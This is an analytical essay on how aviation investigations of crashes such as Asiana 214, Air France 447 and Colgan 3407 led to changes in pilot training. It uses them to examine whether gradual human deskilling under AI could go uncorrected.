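# How aviation learns from investigated crashes, and why a slow loss of human skill to AI may go uncorrected

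## Skill loss under automation and the claim about missing crashes

Automation dependence means that people can no longer do a task acceptably without the machine that usually does it. It often grows out of deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Researchers worried about both in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits decades before artificial intelligence (AI) began to draft contracts, read scans and write code. Writers on AI often make comparisons with airlines, because airlines automated early and because governments investigate airline crashes and publish their findings. These writers reason that when pilots' skills fade, an accident eventually exposes the weakness and training changes, but that a society that hands its work to AI might lose competence without an accident to reveal the loss.

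### How automation removes practice and leaves responsibility

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, gave the standard account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates every task that can be automated and leaves the operator the rest. The operator is left mostly with checking that the machine works and taking over when it does not, and both jobs require skills that the operator has stopped using.

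Manual control depends on fine timing, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may therefore perform like a novice when he takes over. If he has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and he needs more skill than usual.

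Mental skills fade in the same way. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching alone does little. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it, time that an operator called in by an alarm does not have.

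Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments have shown that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person also has no good standard for checking its decisions.

Two of her remarks bear directly on AI. The first is that the automated plants of 1983 were monitored by former manual operators, and so were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The second is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on human training. She proposed short daily periods of hands-on control, or simulator practice where that was impractical, but conceded that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has foreseen. She reasons from laboratory and industrial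 findings about memory, attention and control. She gives no rate at which skill fades, so her paper cannot be used to predict when a given workforce will become unable to cope.

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 thirty years later shows the mechanism in a cockpit. On July 6, 2013, the Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in good weather, and three of its 291 passengers died. The captain at the controls was training on the 777 under an instructor. According to *Operational Factors*, a presentation by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), he was making his first visual approach outside a simulator without a glideslope, the radio signal that marks the correct descent path.

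According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high, so the pilot chose an autopilot mode to descend faster. But the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust to idle, which switched the autothrottle, which normally holds the speed, to a mode that did not. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The speed fell below the proper 137 knots and kept falling. The crew began to abort the landing only below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

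Asiana's policy called for maximum use of automation, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB presentation describes the captain as experienced but short on "critical flying skills". *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that William Bramble, one of the investigators, explained the gap in terms close to Bainbridge's. He said the mental skills for managing a descent can atrophy because precise guidance relieves the pilot of that work.

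The accident does not show the effect of skill loss alone, because the NTSB also listed fatigue, poor documentation of a complicated autothrottle, unclear communication and weak supervision by the instructor. Code7700, a website on flying, emphasizes the other pilots' reluctance to be more forceful. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* notes that the board found the pilots' certification and qualification "were not factors in the accident". That finding is consistent with the remark about missing skills, because a pilot can hold every required certificate and still lack practice in a task that automation normally does.

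### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and who does the losing

The captain struggled partly because he had not recently practised judging a long descent by eye, and partly because he had never flown this kind of approach in a real 777. Medical writers on AI now distinguish these two problems, reserving "deskilling" for the erosion of an ability someone already has and using "never-skilling" where AI does the work through which the ability would have formed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits these terms to Berzin and Topol, along with "mis-skilling", the learning of wrong habits from faulty AI output.

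A deskilled doctor does worse on an assessment she used to pass, but a trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, therefore conjectures that never-skilling is less visible than deskilling, while acknowledging that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. The remedies also differ, since renewed practice may restore a rusty skill, but a person who never had it needs full training and someone able to give it.

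One rusty specialist is a small problem in a hospital where others can cover, but the problem is more serious when a whole profession trains with AI. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) warns of a generation of clinicians less prepared to work without it. Across a society, averages of individual skill can mislead in either direction. Bownds (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on the familiar observation that nobody knows how to make a pencil, since the job takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. A society can keep a capability that almost none of its members possess, provided some people still hold each part and can teach it. It can also lose the capability when one small group of specialists disappears, however competent everyone else remains.

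Diffuse erosion is a loss of skill spread over many people and years, with no single moment when it happens. It is narrower than gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions. In the argument about aviation, its opposite is a focal event, a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem and that someone can investigate as a single case.

### When a lost skill matters

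Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. *AI as Teammate* takes an example from Ke and colleagues: surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it, and do not need to. The example is imperfect, since surgeons sometimes have to convert a keyhole operation to an open one. But the principle is sound, and it rules out many nostalgic objections to skill loss. Under AI, people still have three uses for skill.

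One is taking over when the AI fails, which is the case Bainbridge describes. How much skill this takes depends on how fast the failure unfolds. A pilot has seconds, whereas an accountant whose software is down may have days.

Another is checking the AI's work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and asks when she would lose the ability to notice that somebody had left out a clause on purpose. The article is an argument, not a study, but it identifies a problem with rules such as the EU's AI Act, which require human oversight of high-risk systems even though overseers stay competent by practicing the work the AI has taken over.

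People also need skill to stop relying on an AI system, for instance because it has proved unsafe or its supplier has withdrawn it. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the problems that remain when an organisation removes an AI system and human ability does not return: too few skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge and less confidence in human judgement. The organisation then needs enough skilled people to do the whole job, rather than just a few experts, or time to train them.

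### The corrective loop

The aftermath of Asiana 214 illustrates the six steps of aviation's corrective loop: signal, investigation, finding, recommendation, enforced change and check.

The crash led to an investigation by the NTSB, which Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB adopted its report, with a finding of probable cause, on June 24, 2014. Three weeks later, its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to Asiana's chief executive, urged him among other things to "provide for more manual flight", both in training and on ordinary flights, and asked for a reply within 90 days. The investigation produced 27 recommendations in all, 15 of them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

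The recommendations in a letter of this kind are not binding, so enforcing change is a separate step that falls to the regulator. According to the NTSB presentation, the FAA had addressed the need for manual flying with an advisory notice and new required training for US airlines. Asiana, a Korean carrier, said it had already carried out the training recommendations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and Rosenkrans reported that the airline had added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus.

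As a check, the NTSB keeps a public status for each recommendation. According to its *Status Explanation*, a recommendation stays "open" until the recipient has taken sufficient action. The status shows whether the recipient acted, but only measurement or later accidents can show whether pilots then fly better.

The letter came just over a year after the crash. The response delay, meaning the time from the start of a decline until a correction is in force, must have been longer, because the airline's automation policy was already limiting its pilots' practice before the crash.

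### The claim, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the worry about AI becomes an argument with five premises:

1. In aviation, the loss of skill to automation surfaces in focal events.
2. Independent bodies investigate those events.
3. Their findings change how pilots train.
4. Diffuse erosion under AI has no counterpart to the focal event, the investigation or the resulting change.
5. The loss can pass a recovery threshold, the point past which a skill no longer comes back under ordinary conditions or comes back too slowly to matter, before anyone corrects it.

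A society that hands its work to AI may therefore lose skills it still needs and fail to correct the loss while recovery is still possible.

The premises about aviation supply the contrast with AI, and the conclusion could hold even if they were false. If crashes turned out to correct pilots' skills poorly, there would be no less reason to worry about AI, because even an industry that can investigate its crashes would be struggling to keep its people in practice. The case for the danger depends on premises 4 and 5, and on the assumption that people still need the skill for one of the three uses above.

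Accident reports support premise 1 when they trace a crew's errors to a lack of practice caused by automation. Asiana 214 and Air France 447, which was lost over the Atlantic in 2009, are possible examples. Evidence that crews who fly less by hand make more such errors would be stronger. The premise is weaker if skills declined for years without an accident, or if the accidents had too many causes to isolate the effect of lost skill. It may also be weakening over time, because safer flying leaves fewer crashes that could reveal a lost skill. Barry Strauch, a retired NTSB official, recalled in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), his reassessment of Bainbridge, that two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States around 1983. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet accident was Asiana 214.

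Premise 2 is the least disputed. Governments investigate airline accidents under international rules, but reports that stop at "pilot error" without examining how much practice the pilot had could weaken the premise.

For premise 3, revised syllabuses and new rules are evidence of change, and errors that do not recur are evidence that the change worked. Errors that recur count against the premise. Strauch documented three accidents, in New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, in which pilots failed to monitor airspeed after delegating its control to the autothrottle. The autothrottle had malfunctioned in the first two accidents and worked as designed in the third, but the human error was the same. Strauch also observed that such repetition is rare in aviation, because the industry typically responds to an error by changing training, procedures or oversight. His evidence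 shows a loop that usually works but failed on the kind of error that automation encourages.

Premise 4 needs cases in which people lost skill to AI and no institution was responsible for noticing. Ehsan, McNutt and Passi (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year and found that early gains hid what they call "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgement. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, an article in Communications of the ACM, quotes Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on human-AI work at Aarhus University, predicting that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight".

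Three kinds of evidence would weaken Premise 4: that skills are not eroding, that erosion does produce focal events (such as an outage during which a hospital cannot cope), or that some other signal can reveal it as a crash would. In the best-known field study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it detected precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: only nineteen doctors took part, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and secondary measures showed no significant decline. If the result stands, it supports the existence of erosion but also shows that routine records can reveal it without a disaster. Any proof of diffuse erosion raises the same difficulty, because the proof is itself a signal. Premise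 4 is therefore strongest as a claim about the later steps of the loop, namely that nobody has a duty to investigate such a signal or the power to make anyone act on it.

Premise 5 requires the response delay to exceed the time it takes to reach the recovery threshold. If correction comes sooner, even a long, unnoticed decline does limited damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how society might reach this threshold. Each decision to delegate a task to AI is reasonable by itself but makes independent action slightly harder, until society has dismantled so much of what it needs to function without AI that reversal becomes practically impossible. Grey and Segerie do not measure where the threshold lies. Evidence for the premise would have to come from skills that communities wanted back and could not rebuild. Evidence that people relearn quickly, or that small groups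 of practitioners keep a skill alive for others, would weigh against it.

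## How a crash becomes a change in pilot training

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French authority for civil aviation accidents, spent three years investigating the cause and published a second-by-second account of the pilots' actions and a list of the changes that followed. The case is therefore a test of premises 1 to 3: that skill lost to automation becomes visible in crashes, that independent bodies investigate those crashes, and that their findings change training.

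### From iced probes to an unrecognized stall

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots, so that one could rest. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC, according to the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The two copilots stayed at the controls while the aircraft cruised on autopilot at 35,000 feet.

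At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers detected the inconsistent speeds and switched to alternate law, a mode in which they no longer prevent a stall.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The aircraft was not yet close to stalling. The crew needed to keep it steady, set a safe pitch and thrust, and work through the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the copilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds and rolled the aircraft from side to side with large control movements. The aircraft climbed and slowed. His colleague said at 2:10:16 that they had lost the speed readings, and asked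 him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but neither called for the procedure.

The stall warning, which had sounded briefly at the start, came on again at 2:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. By the time the captain returned, at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. The warning then stopped, because the computers reject the data it relies on when the measured speed is below 60 knots. About half a minute later the pilot pushed the nose down, which made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

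The false speed readings lasted 61 seconds at most, and 29 seconds on the left-hand display. The original fault was of a known type, and the crew's response in the first minute made it fatal.

### What made the crash possible to investigate

An inquiry into the loss of Flight 447 was mandatory, so nobody had to argue for one. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the definition of an accident includes a missing aircraft. Flight 447 had disappeared over international waters, so the duty fell to France, where the aircraft was registered. Air France alerted the BEA that morning, and two investigators left for Brazil the same evening, days before searchers found the first floating wreckage.

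The investigators knew when and where the aircraft had last transmitted its position, but finding the wreck was slow. One search in 2010 covered 6,300 square kilometres without success. Searchers located the wreck on April 2, 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres and about 6.5 nautical miles from the last position. They brought up the two flight recorders a month later, 23 months after the crash. Within two weeks the BEA had 1,300 parameters of flight data and two hours of cockpit audio.

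The BEA's recommendations changed once it had the recordings. In December 2009 it made recommendations on flight recorders and the certification of equipment such as pitot probes. It first called for training in manual flying in July 2011, less than three months after recovering the recorders. It then set up a human factors group that included a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science to explain the pilots' behaviour. If the recorders had never been recovered, the investigation would probably have produced much more advice about equipment than about people.

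Annex 13 also governs who investigates. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, the investigating authority must be independent of the state's aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) gives the purpose of this independence as avoiding conflicts of interest and outside interference in determining causes. Regulators set the training requirements and inspect the airlines, so an investigation may find fault with their work. In this case the BEA criticized the French regulator, whose inspections of Air France had never detected the copilots' weaknesses in manual flying. An investigator who worked for that regulator would have found this criticism harder to write.

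The United States has the same arrangement. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and moved it out in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) explains that the department has wide regulatory responsibilities, and that an accident may point to failings in the system it runs.

Neither body assigns blame. The EU regulation defines a cause in a way that implies no fault or legal liability, and leaves those questions to the courts. An investigator can therefore write that a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and then ask why a qualified pilot would do so.

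### What the copilots had not practised

Both copilots held the required licences and ratings, but the BEA found that neither had received in-flight training at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had experienced unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but knew it was coming. Their latest training records included no practice in recovering from a stall at high altitude.

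They got little practice in their ordinary work either. In the six months before the accident, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. His colleague had logged 204 hours, with 11 take-offs and 9 landings. Long-haul pilots do most of their hand flying just after take-off and just before landing, so both men had probably spent nearly all of those hours monitoring the autopilot.

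The evidence fits never-skilling better than deskilling. The autopilot normally flew the cruise, and no rule had required the copilots to learn to fly it by hand. Nothing in the BEA's findings suggests that they had once been good at flying an A330 by hand at 35,000 feet and then lost the ability. The accident therefore supports a modified version of premise 1, in which a crash exposes a gap in skill that automation had made harmless on ordinary flights. It is much weaker evidence that a skill had declined.

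The accident also does not isolate the effect of training. The BEA listed other factors, including the copilots' surprise, the lack of a clear message that the speeds were inconsistent, and the brief early stall warnings, which the copilots may have taken for false alarms. The flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer, may have led him to believe that his inputs were right. Safety planners had assumed that any crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but this crew lost control of it, which made diagnosis impossible.

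### The recommendations and the first changes

The BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them on search and rescue, flight recorders and cockpit displays. It addressed the nine on training, instructors or simulators to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's regulator. In 2011 the BEA asked EASA to require regular exercises in flying by hand through the approach to a stall and the recovery, including at high altitude. The other eight came in the BEA's final report in July 2012, in which it asked for practice in all the degraded control modes, a better understanding of the physics of flight, common standards for instructors and more realistic simulators.

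Several of the BEA's recommendations dealt with surprise. The BEA described existing exercises as repetitive and well known to crews. *Expect the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2012) centres its account of the report on this criticism. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a loss of airspeed can carry out the procedure without showing that he would recognize the problem over the ocean at night. The BEA wanted trainers to build surprise into the exercises.

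Air France had already made changes before this. It began replacing the type of probe involved in April 2009 and finished by June 11, ten days after the crash. That summer it gave its Airbus crews an extra simulator session, which covered high-altitude flight in alternate law, the approach to a stall with the warning sounding, and landing without speed readings. In September 2009 Airbus recommended a similar session to its customers. In March 2010 Air France changed its rules so that a captain going to rest had to name the copilot who would replace him.

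These changes came well before anyone had recovered the flight recorders, and the airline's early guess about what its pilots needed was largely right. So a crash can prompt an airline to retrain its own crews before the investigation is finished. The investigation added a detailed explanation of the crash, which gave grounds for requiring the same training at airlines that had not just lost an aircraft.

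EASA had acted first on equipment. Every EASA measure that the BEA listed in July 2012 concerned probes, the autopilot or certification in icing conditions. This was partly because EASA had only just received eight of the nine recommendations on training. The United States offers a fuller record of how a recommendation becomes a binding training rule.

### Colgan 3407 and the American training rule

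On February 12, 2009, less than four months before the loss of flight 447, a Colgan Air turboprop flying from Newark to Buffalo crashed into a house. The crash killed 50 people, including one on the ground, according to the aviation news service AIN (2010). The aircraft had slowed during the approach, and neither pilot reacted. When the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn that a stall was near, the captain pulled the column back, although he should have pushed it forward. The wing stalled. Another device, the stick pusher, then moved to lower the nose, but he overrode it.

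The NTSB adopted its report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), ten days before the first anniversary of the crash. One of its 46 findings was that ice had not affected the crew's ability to fly the aircraft. The captain's reaction was inconsistent with his training and looked like "startle and confusion". He had never built a good foundation in instrument flying, and nobody had properly dealt with his continuing weaknesses. Colgan's training records were not detailed enough to show the trend.

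The NTSB also found that the stall training airlines then used had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall and did not teach recovery from a fully developed one. Like the pilots of flight 447, the crew lacked a skill that their training should have given them. The NTSB did not attribute the captain's errors to reliance on automation in any of its 46 findings, so Colgan is poor evidence about deskilling, though it is good evidence about how a crash changes training.

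The NTSB sent 25 recommendations to the FAA. Its chair, Deborah Hersman, doubted that they would have much effect. According to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*, she told reporters that the FAA had not heeded the board's recommendations and said, "It's the same thing over and over again." Relatives of the dead planned to walk the last miles of the flight's route in protest on the anniversary. They later submitted comments on the FAA's proposed rule as an organized group. A slow loss of skill would not create such a group, because it would have no identifiable victims.

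In a law of August 1, 2010, Congress ordered the FAA to require training in recognizing, avoiding and recovering from stalls and upsets (when a plane unintentionally tilts to an extreme angle), and to make airlines give remedial training to pilots who performed poorly. Much of the groundwork already existed. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), the resulting rule, traces its origin to a committee formed in 2004 and a proposal published a month before the crash. The FAA revised that proposal in 2011 and received about 130 comments. Airlines and trade associations objected that it was too prescriptive and that the FAA had underestimated the costs. The FAA eventually dropped a planned overhaul of the training regulations because it would have taken too long to finish, and kept the parts it thought would do most for safety.

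The rule requires pilots to train in a full flight simulator when they qualify on an aircraft and again in refresher training. They practise recovering from a full stall and from an upset. They also practise flying by hand in slow flight, during arrivals and departures, and without reliable airspeed, the situation the crew of flight 447 failed to handle. Classroom teaching on stalls and upsets adds two hours to initial training and half an hour to refresher courses.

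A separate rule, the FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), raised the entry standard for copilots to an airline transport certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. But hours are a rough measure of the relevant skill, as the copilot who stalled flight 447 had 2,936.

### Ten years from crash to compliance

The dates in the FAA's rule and the NTSB's report give the length of each step.

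| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| February 12, 2009 | Colgan 3407 crashes | |
| February 2, 2010 | NTSB adopts its report | just under 1 year |
| August 1, 2010 | Congress orders new training rules | nearly 1 year 6 months |
| November 12, 2013 | FAA publishes the training rule | 4 years 9 months |
| March 12, 2014 | The rule takes effect | 5 years 1 month |
| March 12, 2019 | Deadline for the new pilot training | 10 years 1 month |

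The investigation took about a tenth of this time. Almost half of the delay was the five years that the FAA gave airlines to comply. The FAA justified the five years on the grounds that airlines had to upgrade their simulators before they could teach full stalls realistically, and that it had yet to write the standards for the upgrades.

Some improvements reached pilots in less than ten years. In June 2009 the FAA began checking whether 85 airlines had systems for remedial training, and by January 2010 all of them had at least part of one. The FAA published guidance on stall training in August 2012, and it urged airlines to adopt the new exercises early.

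In another respect ten years is too short, because the response delay here starts when the training first became inadequate. The NTSB had recommended upset training in 1996, about 23 years before the deadline, and the FAA counted the Colgan crash as the last of 11 accidents since 1988 that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. Those accidents killed 601 people. So even an industry with a duty to investigate, recorders and a dedicated regulator can take decades to close a gap in training after its investigators have pointed it out.

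### Why investigators can only recommend

The BEA's recommendations, like the NTSB's letter to Asiana, are not binding. EU law defines a safety recommendation as a proposal. According to aviationreporting.eu's *Safety Recommendations*, recipients must reply within 90 days and describe the action they have taken or are considering.

The NTSB can recommend whatever its investigators think would prevent the next accident, but the FAA has to consider the cost. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston, Sterman and colleagues in *Up in the Air* that any rule the agency proposes needs a cost-benefit analysis, a requirement the NTSB does not face. They also reviewed the correspondence on recommendations where the NTSB judged the FAA's response unacceptable, and found the word "cost" in 90 cases.

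Accidents draw attention to a weakness, and they also provide the figures used to justify the cost of correcting it. The FAA estimated the benefits of its training rule from past accidents, including the 11 it had identified. If skills faded without causing accidents, there would be almost no benefits to count in such an estimate, even if everyone agreed that the skills were fading.

Regulators can also issue advice, which is quicker than a rule but weaker. In 2013 the FAA published a safety alert recommending that airlines emphasize manual flying, in training and on ordinary flights, so that pilots would keep the skill. This measure targets deskilling most directly because it covers everyday flying, whereas the binding rule covers simulator sessions. But the NTSB had concluded after the Colgan crash that such alerts were ineffective for safety-critical information, because nobody had to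 check or document how airlines responded.

### How many recommendations lead to action

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the NTSB has closed across all forms of transport, according to its report to Congress. That figure leaves out recommendations that are still open. An older table, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), lists rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates that steady are probably running totals, which would barely change in a bad year.

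Recent results in aviation are less impressive. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) tracked all 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025, the NTSB had closed 80 (43%) as acceptably carried out and 29 as unacceptable. Another 69 were still open, and it had reconsidered the remaining nine or dropped them as no longer applicable. Of the 109 closed as either acceptable or unacceptable, 73% were acceptable. About a third of the closed recommendations had taken more than 1,766 days, or nearly five years.

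Roggow also observed that recommendations about training, and about pilots' experience and knowledge, seemed to receive unacceptable responses more often than others. He sorted the recommendations himself and ran no statistical test, so this is only weak evidence. But premise 3 depends on these kinds of recommendations, and the overall rate may make the responses to them look better than they were.

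Government can act fast when the remedy is simple. Roggow describes an urgent recommendation to stop open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not quickly release. The FAA prohibited those flights three days later. In March 2025, weeks after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on separating their routes, and the NTSB says the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. The investigation went on to produce 50 recommendations. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, was still pressing for their adoption six months after the final report. A regulator can close a route with a single order, but new training needs equipment, instructors and time in every pilot's schedule.

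### Whether the new training worked

The FAA based its case for the rule on a forecast. Its analysts reviewed past accidents and judged which ones the new training might have prevented or mitigated. They thought it would probably have done so in the Colgan crash, which is plausible because the crew would have practised the manoeuvre that the captain got wrong. But the estimate assumes that pilots who recover from a stall in a simulator will also recover from one that surprises them, and flight 447 had shown how badly a rehearsed procedure can transfer to a real emergency.

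It takes years of accident records to show whether the training prevents these accidents. Eleven accidents in 22 years is one every two years. If they happened at random at that rate, a given six-year period would have none about one time in twenty. So even if the training had eliminated them from the deadline onwards, the absence of crashes would not have been persuasive until about 2025. Stalls account for only some of the 11, so it would take longer to show that the training prevents stall accidents.

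Other reforms could also explain any change in the crash rate. In the same years, the FAA raised the experience required of copilots and pushed airlines to adopt formal systems for managing risk, and it acknowledged in 2013 that it still had to assess the cumulative effect of these reforms. Testing pilots with unannounced stalls in a simulator, before and after the new training, would show whether the training works sooner and more clearly than waiting for crashes.

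## What aviation failed to see before its crashes

The crew of flight 447 faced a fault that other crews had met and survived. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents in which A330s and A340s had lost speed readings in cruise, probably because water or ice had blocked at least two pitot probes. Twelve of the 16 happened in the last 15 months of that period. Such incidents are precursors, minor events that show the same weakness as a later accident but cause little or no harm. Airlines and regulators also had reports and test results suggesting that pilots' skills were weak. If they could have acted on this evidence but did not, then aviation also left weaknesses uncorrected before its crashes, as people worry will happen with AI, and the usual contrast between the two looks too strong.

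### Crews who lost their airspeed and landed safely

To learn how other pilots had coped, the BEA studied 13 cases from five airlines for which it had crew reports and flight recordings. The autopilot disconnected every time. In one case the speed readings were wrong continuously for three minutes and 20 seconds, more than three times as long as on flight 447. Yet apart from a few deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, and none stalled.

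The 13 crews managed this, but the BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, or even its memory items, the first steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. Four crews did not recognize the fault as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. The BEA also compared accounts from a partly overlapping set of 17 events and found that many crews had thought the warning did not fit their situation. It concluded that other pilots could well have ignored the first stall warning, as the crew of flight 447 did.

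These flights ended well mainly because the pilots kept the nose near its cruising position or descended. On November 12, 2003, an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to disaster. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go, and set off the stall warning several times. Unlike the pilots of flight 447, they responded by pushing the nose down hard. For four minutes, the force on the aircraft swung between nearly twice normal gravity and slightly below zero. Its altitude changed by less than 600 feet, so the incident would have seemed mild judged by altitude alone.

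### Why everyone treated the risk as handled

Airbus rated a sudden drop in several speed readings as a "major" failure, on the assumption that airlines trained their crews in the procedure. Under that rating, Airbus did not have to notify the regulator of each incident. It reviewed all 16 incidents, concluded each time that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and left the rating unchanged.

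EASA had taken over responsibility for the continuing airworthiness of these aircraft from the French regulator. After receiving the A330 files in November 2005, it heard of no new cases on Airbus's long-range aircraft until September 2008, when the French regulator forwarded a letter from the director of the airline Air Caraïbes. He reported two losses of airspeed readings and said he had decided to replace the probes on all the airline's A330s. In December, Airbus showed EASA 17 cases since 2003, nine of them from 2008, and could not explain the increase. EASA asked for an annual review. On March 30, 2009, nine weeks before the crash, it wrote that the situation did not justify making new probes mandatory.

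The BEA traced this confidence to the existence of the procedure. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators reasoned that the risk was under control because crews had instructions for the fault and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. They worked on the probes but did not recognize that crews were repeatedly failing to use the procedure. They therefore credited the procedure with safe outcomes in which it had probably played no part.

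Seventeen safe outcomes were also too few to show that the risk was low. If each loss of airspeed had carried a one-in-ten chance of destroying the aircraft, all 17 would still have ended safely about one time in six. The incident record therefore could not rule out a risk that would be intolerable in an airliner.

Air France took the problem seriously. It had its first high-altitude case in May 2008, began reporting cases to Airbus in July, and pressed for a technical solution in the autumn. Its safety staff interviewed most of the pilots involved and analysed recordings from some of the flights. The pilots' accounts did not suggest an immediate danger, so the airline decided the incidents did not immediately affect safety, though it never fully documented that assessment.

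In November 2008 Air France sent its A330 and A340 pilots a note describing six events. The note did not repeat the procedure. It said that crews had felt no approach to a stall even though the stall warning had sounded, which a pilot could reasonably have taken to mean that the warning was false. Airbus had meanwhile told the airline that crews should use the memory items only when safety was at risk, and that this was not the case in cruise. In Air France's simulator exercise for 2008–09, the fault occurred at take-off.

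Air France fitted the new probes to its first aircraft on May 30, two days before the crash. If it had done so across the fleet a few months earlier, flight 447 might have landed safely, but the weakness in its pilots' training would have remained.

### What inspectors and safety reports had shown

Air France already had evidence of that weakness. In 2006 an internal commission reviewed the airline's accidents and incidents since 1985. It found weak piloting abilities in some long-haul pilots and in some pilots who had trained from scratch for the airlines. It described a noticeable loss of common sense and general aeronautical knowledge, and a poor grasp of what was happening when systems failed. Human factors such as decision-making and teamwork had contributed to eight out of ten events it analysed.

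The report describes what looks like a gradual loss of skill across a workforce over two decades. But the commission had no tests from 1985 to compare with tests from 2006, so the "loss" is a judgement by experienced people, not a measured decline. The commission was also partly a response to an accident, since the airline had set it up after several events that included the crash of an Air France jet at Toronto in August 2005.

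In response to the report, Air France restructured its training courses, created a department for risk prevention and began evaluating its crews' professional level. Three years later, neither copilot on flight 447 had practised flying by hand at high altitude. A general finding that some pilots are weak is not enough for a training department to identify the missing exercise. The BEA could identify it after the crash because it had a recording of two pilots who needed it.

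The French regulator was unlikely to discover the weakness on its own. It carried out about 80 inspections a year across Air France's 350,000 flights, or roughly one for every 4,000. A small airline with five long-haul aircraft could expect about one for every 1,000 flights. The inspectors mainly checked compliance with the rules, and the BEA noted that crews know what inspectors expect and usually do it.

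More inspections might have helped, but large amounts of information are hard to sort through. The regulator's safety unit received around 7,000 incident reports from Air France, so many that the important ones were harder to pick out. Many reports also lacked enough information to judge how serious the event was, and crews often reported incidents too imprecisely or too late for investigators to obtain the cockpit recording. Crash investigators, by contrast, have a single event and enough time and money to study every second of it.

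### Evidence of weak flying skills in the United States

In the United States, an FAA team reported in 1996 on how crews work with automated flight decks. In 2013 a working group of government and industry experts identified weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills that had led to more errors when flying by hand. The FAA published a binding training rule the same year and set the compliance deadline for 2019, 23 years after the first report.

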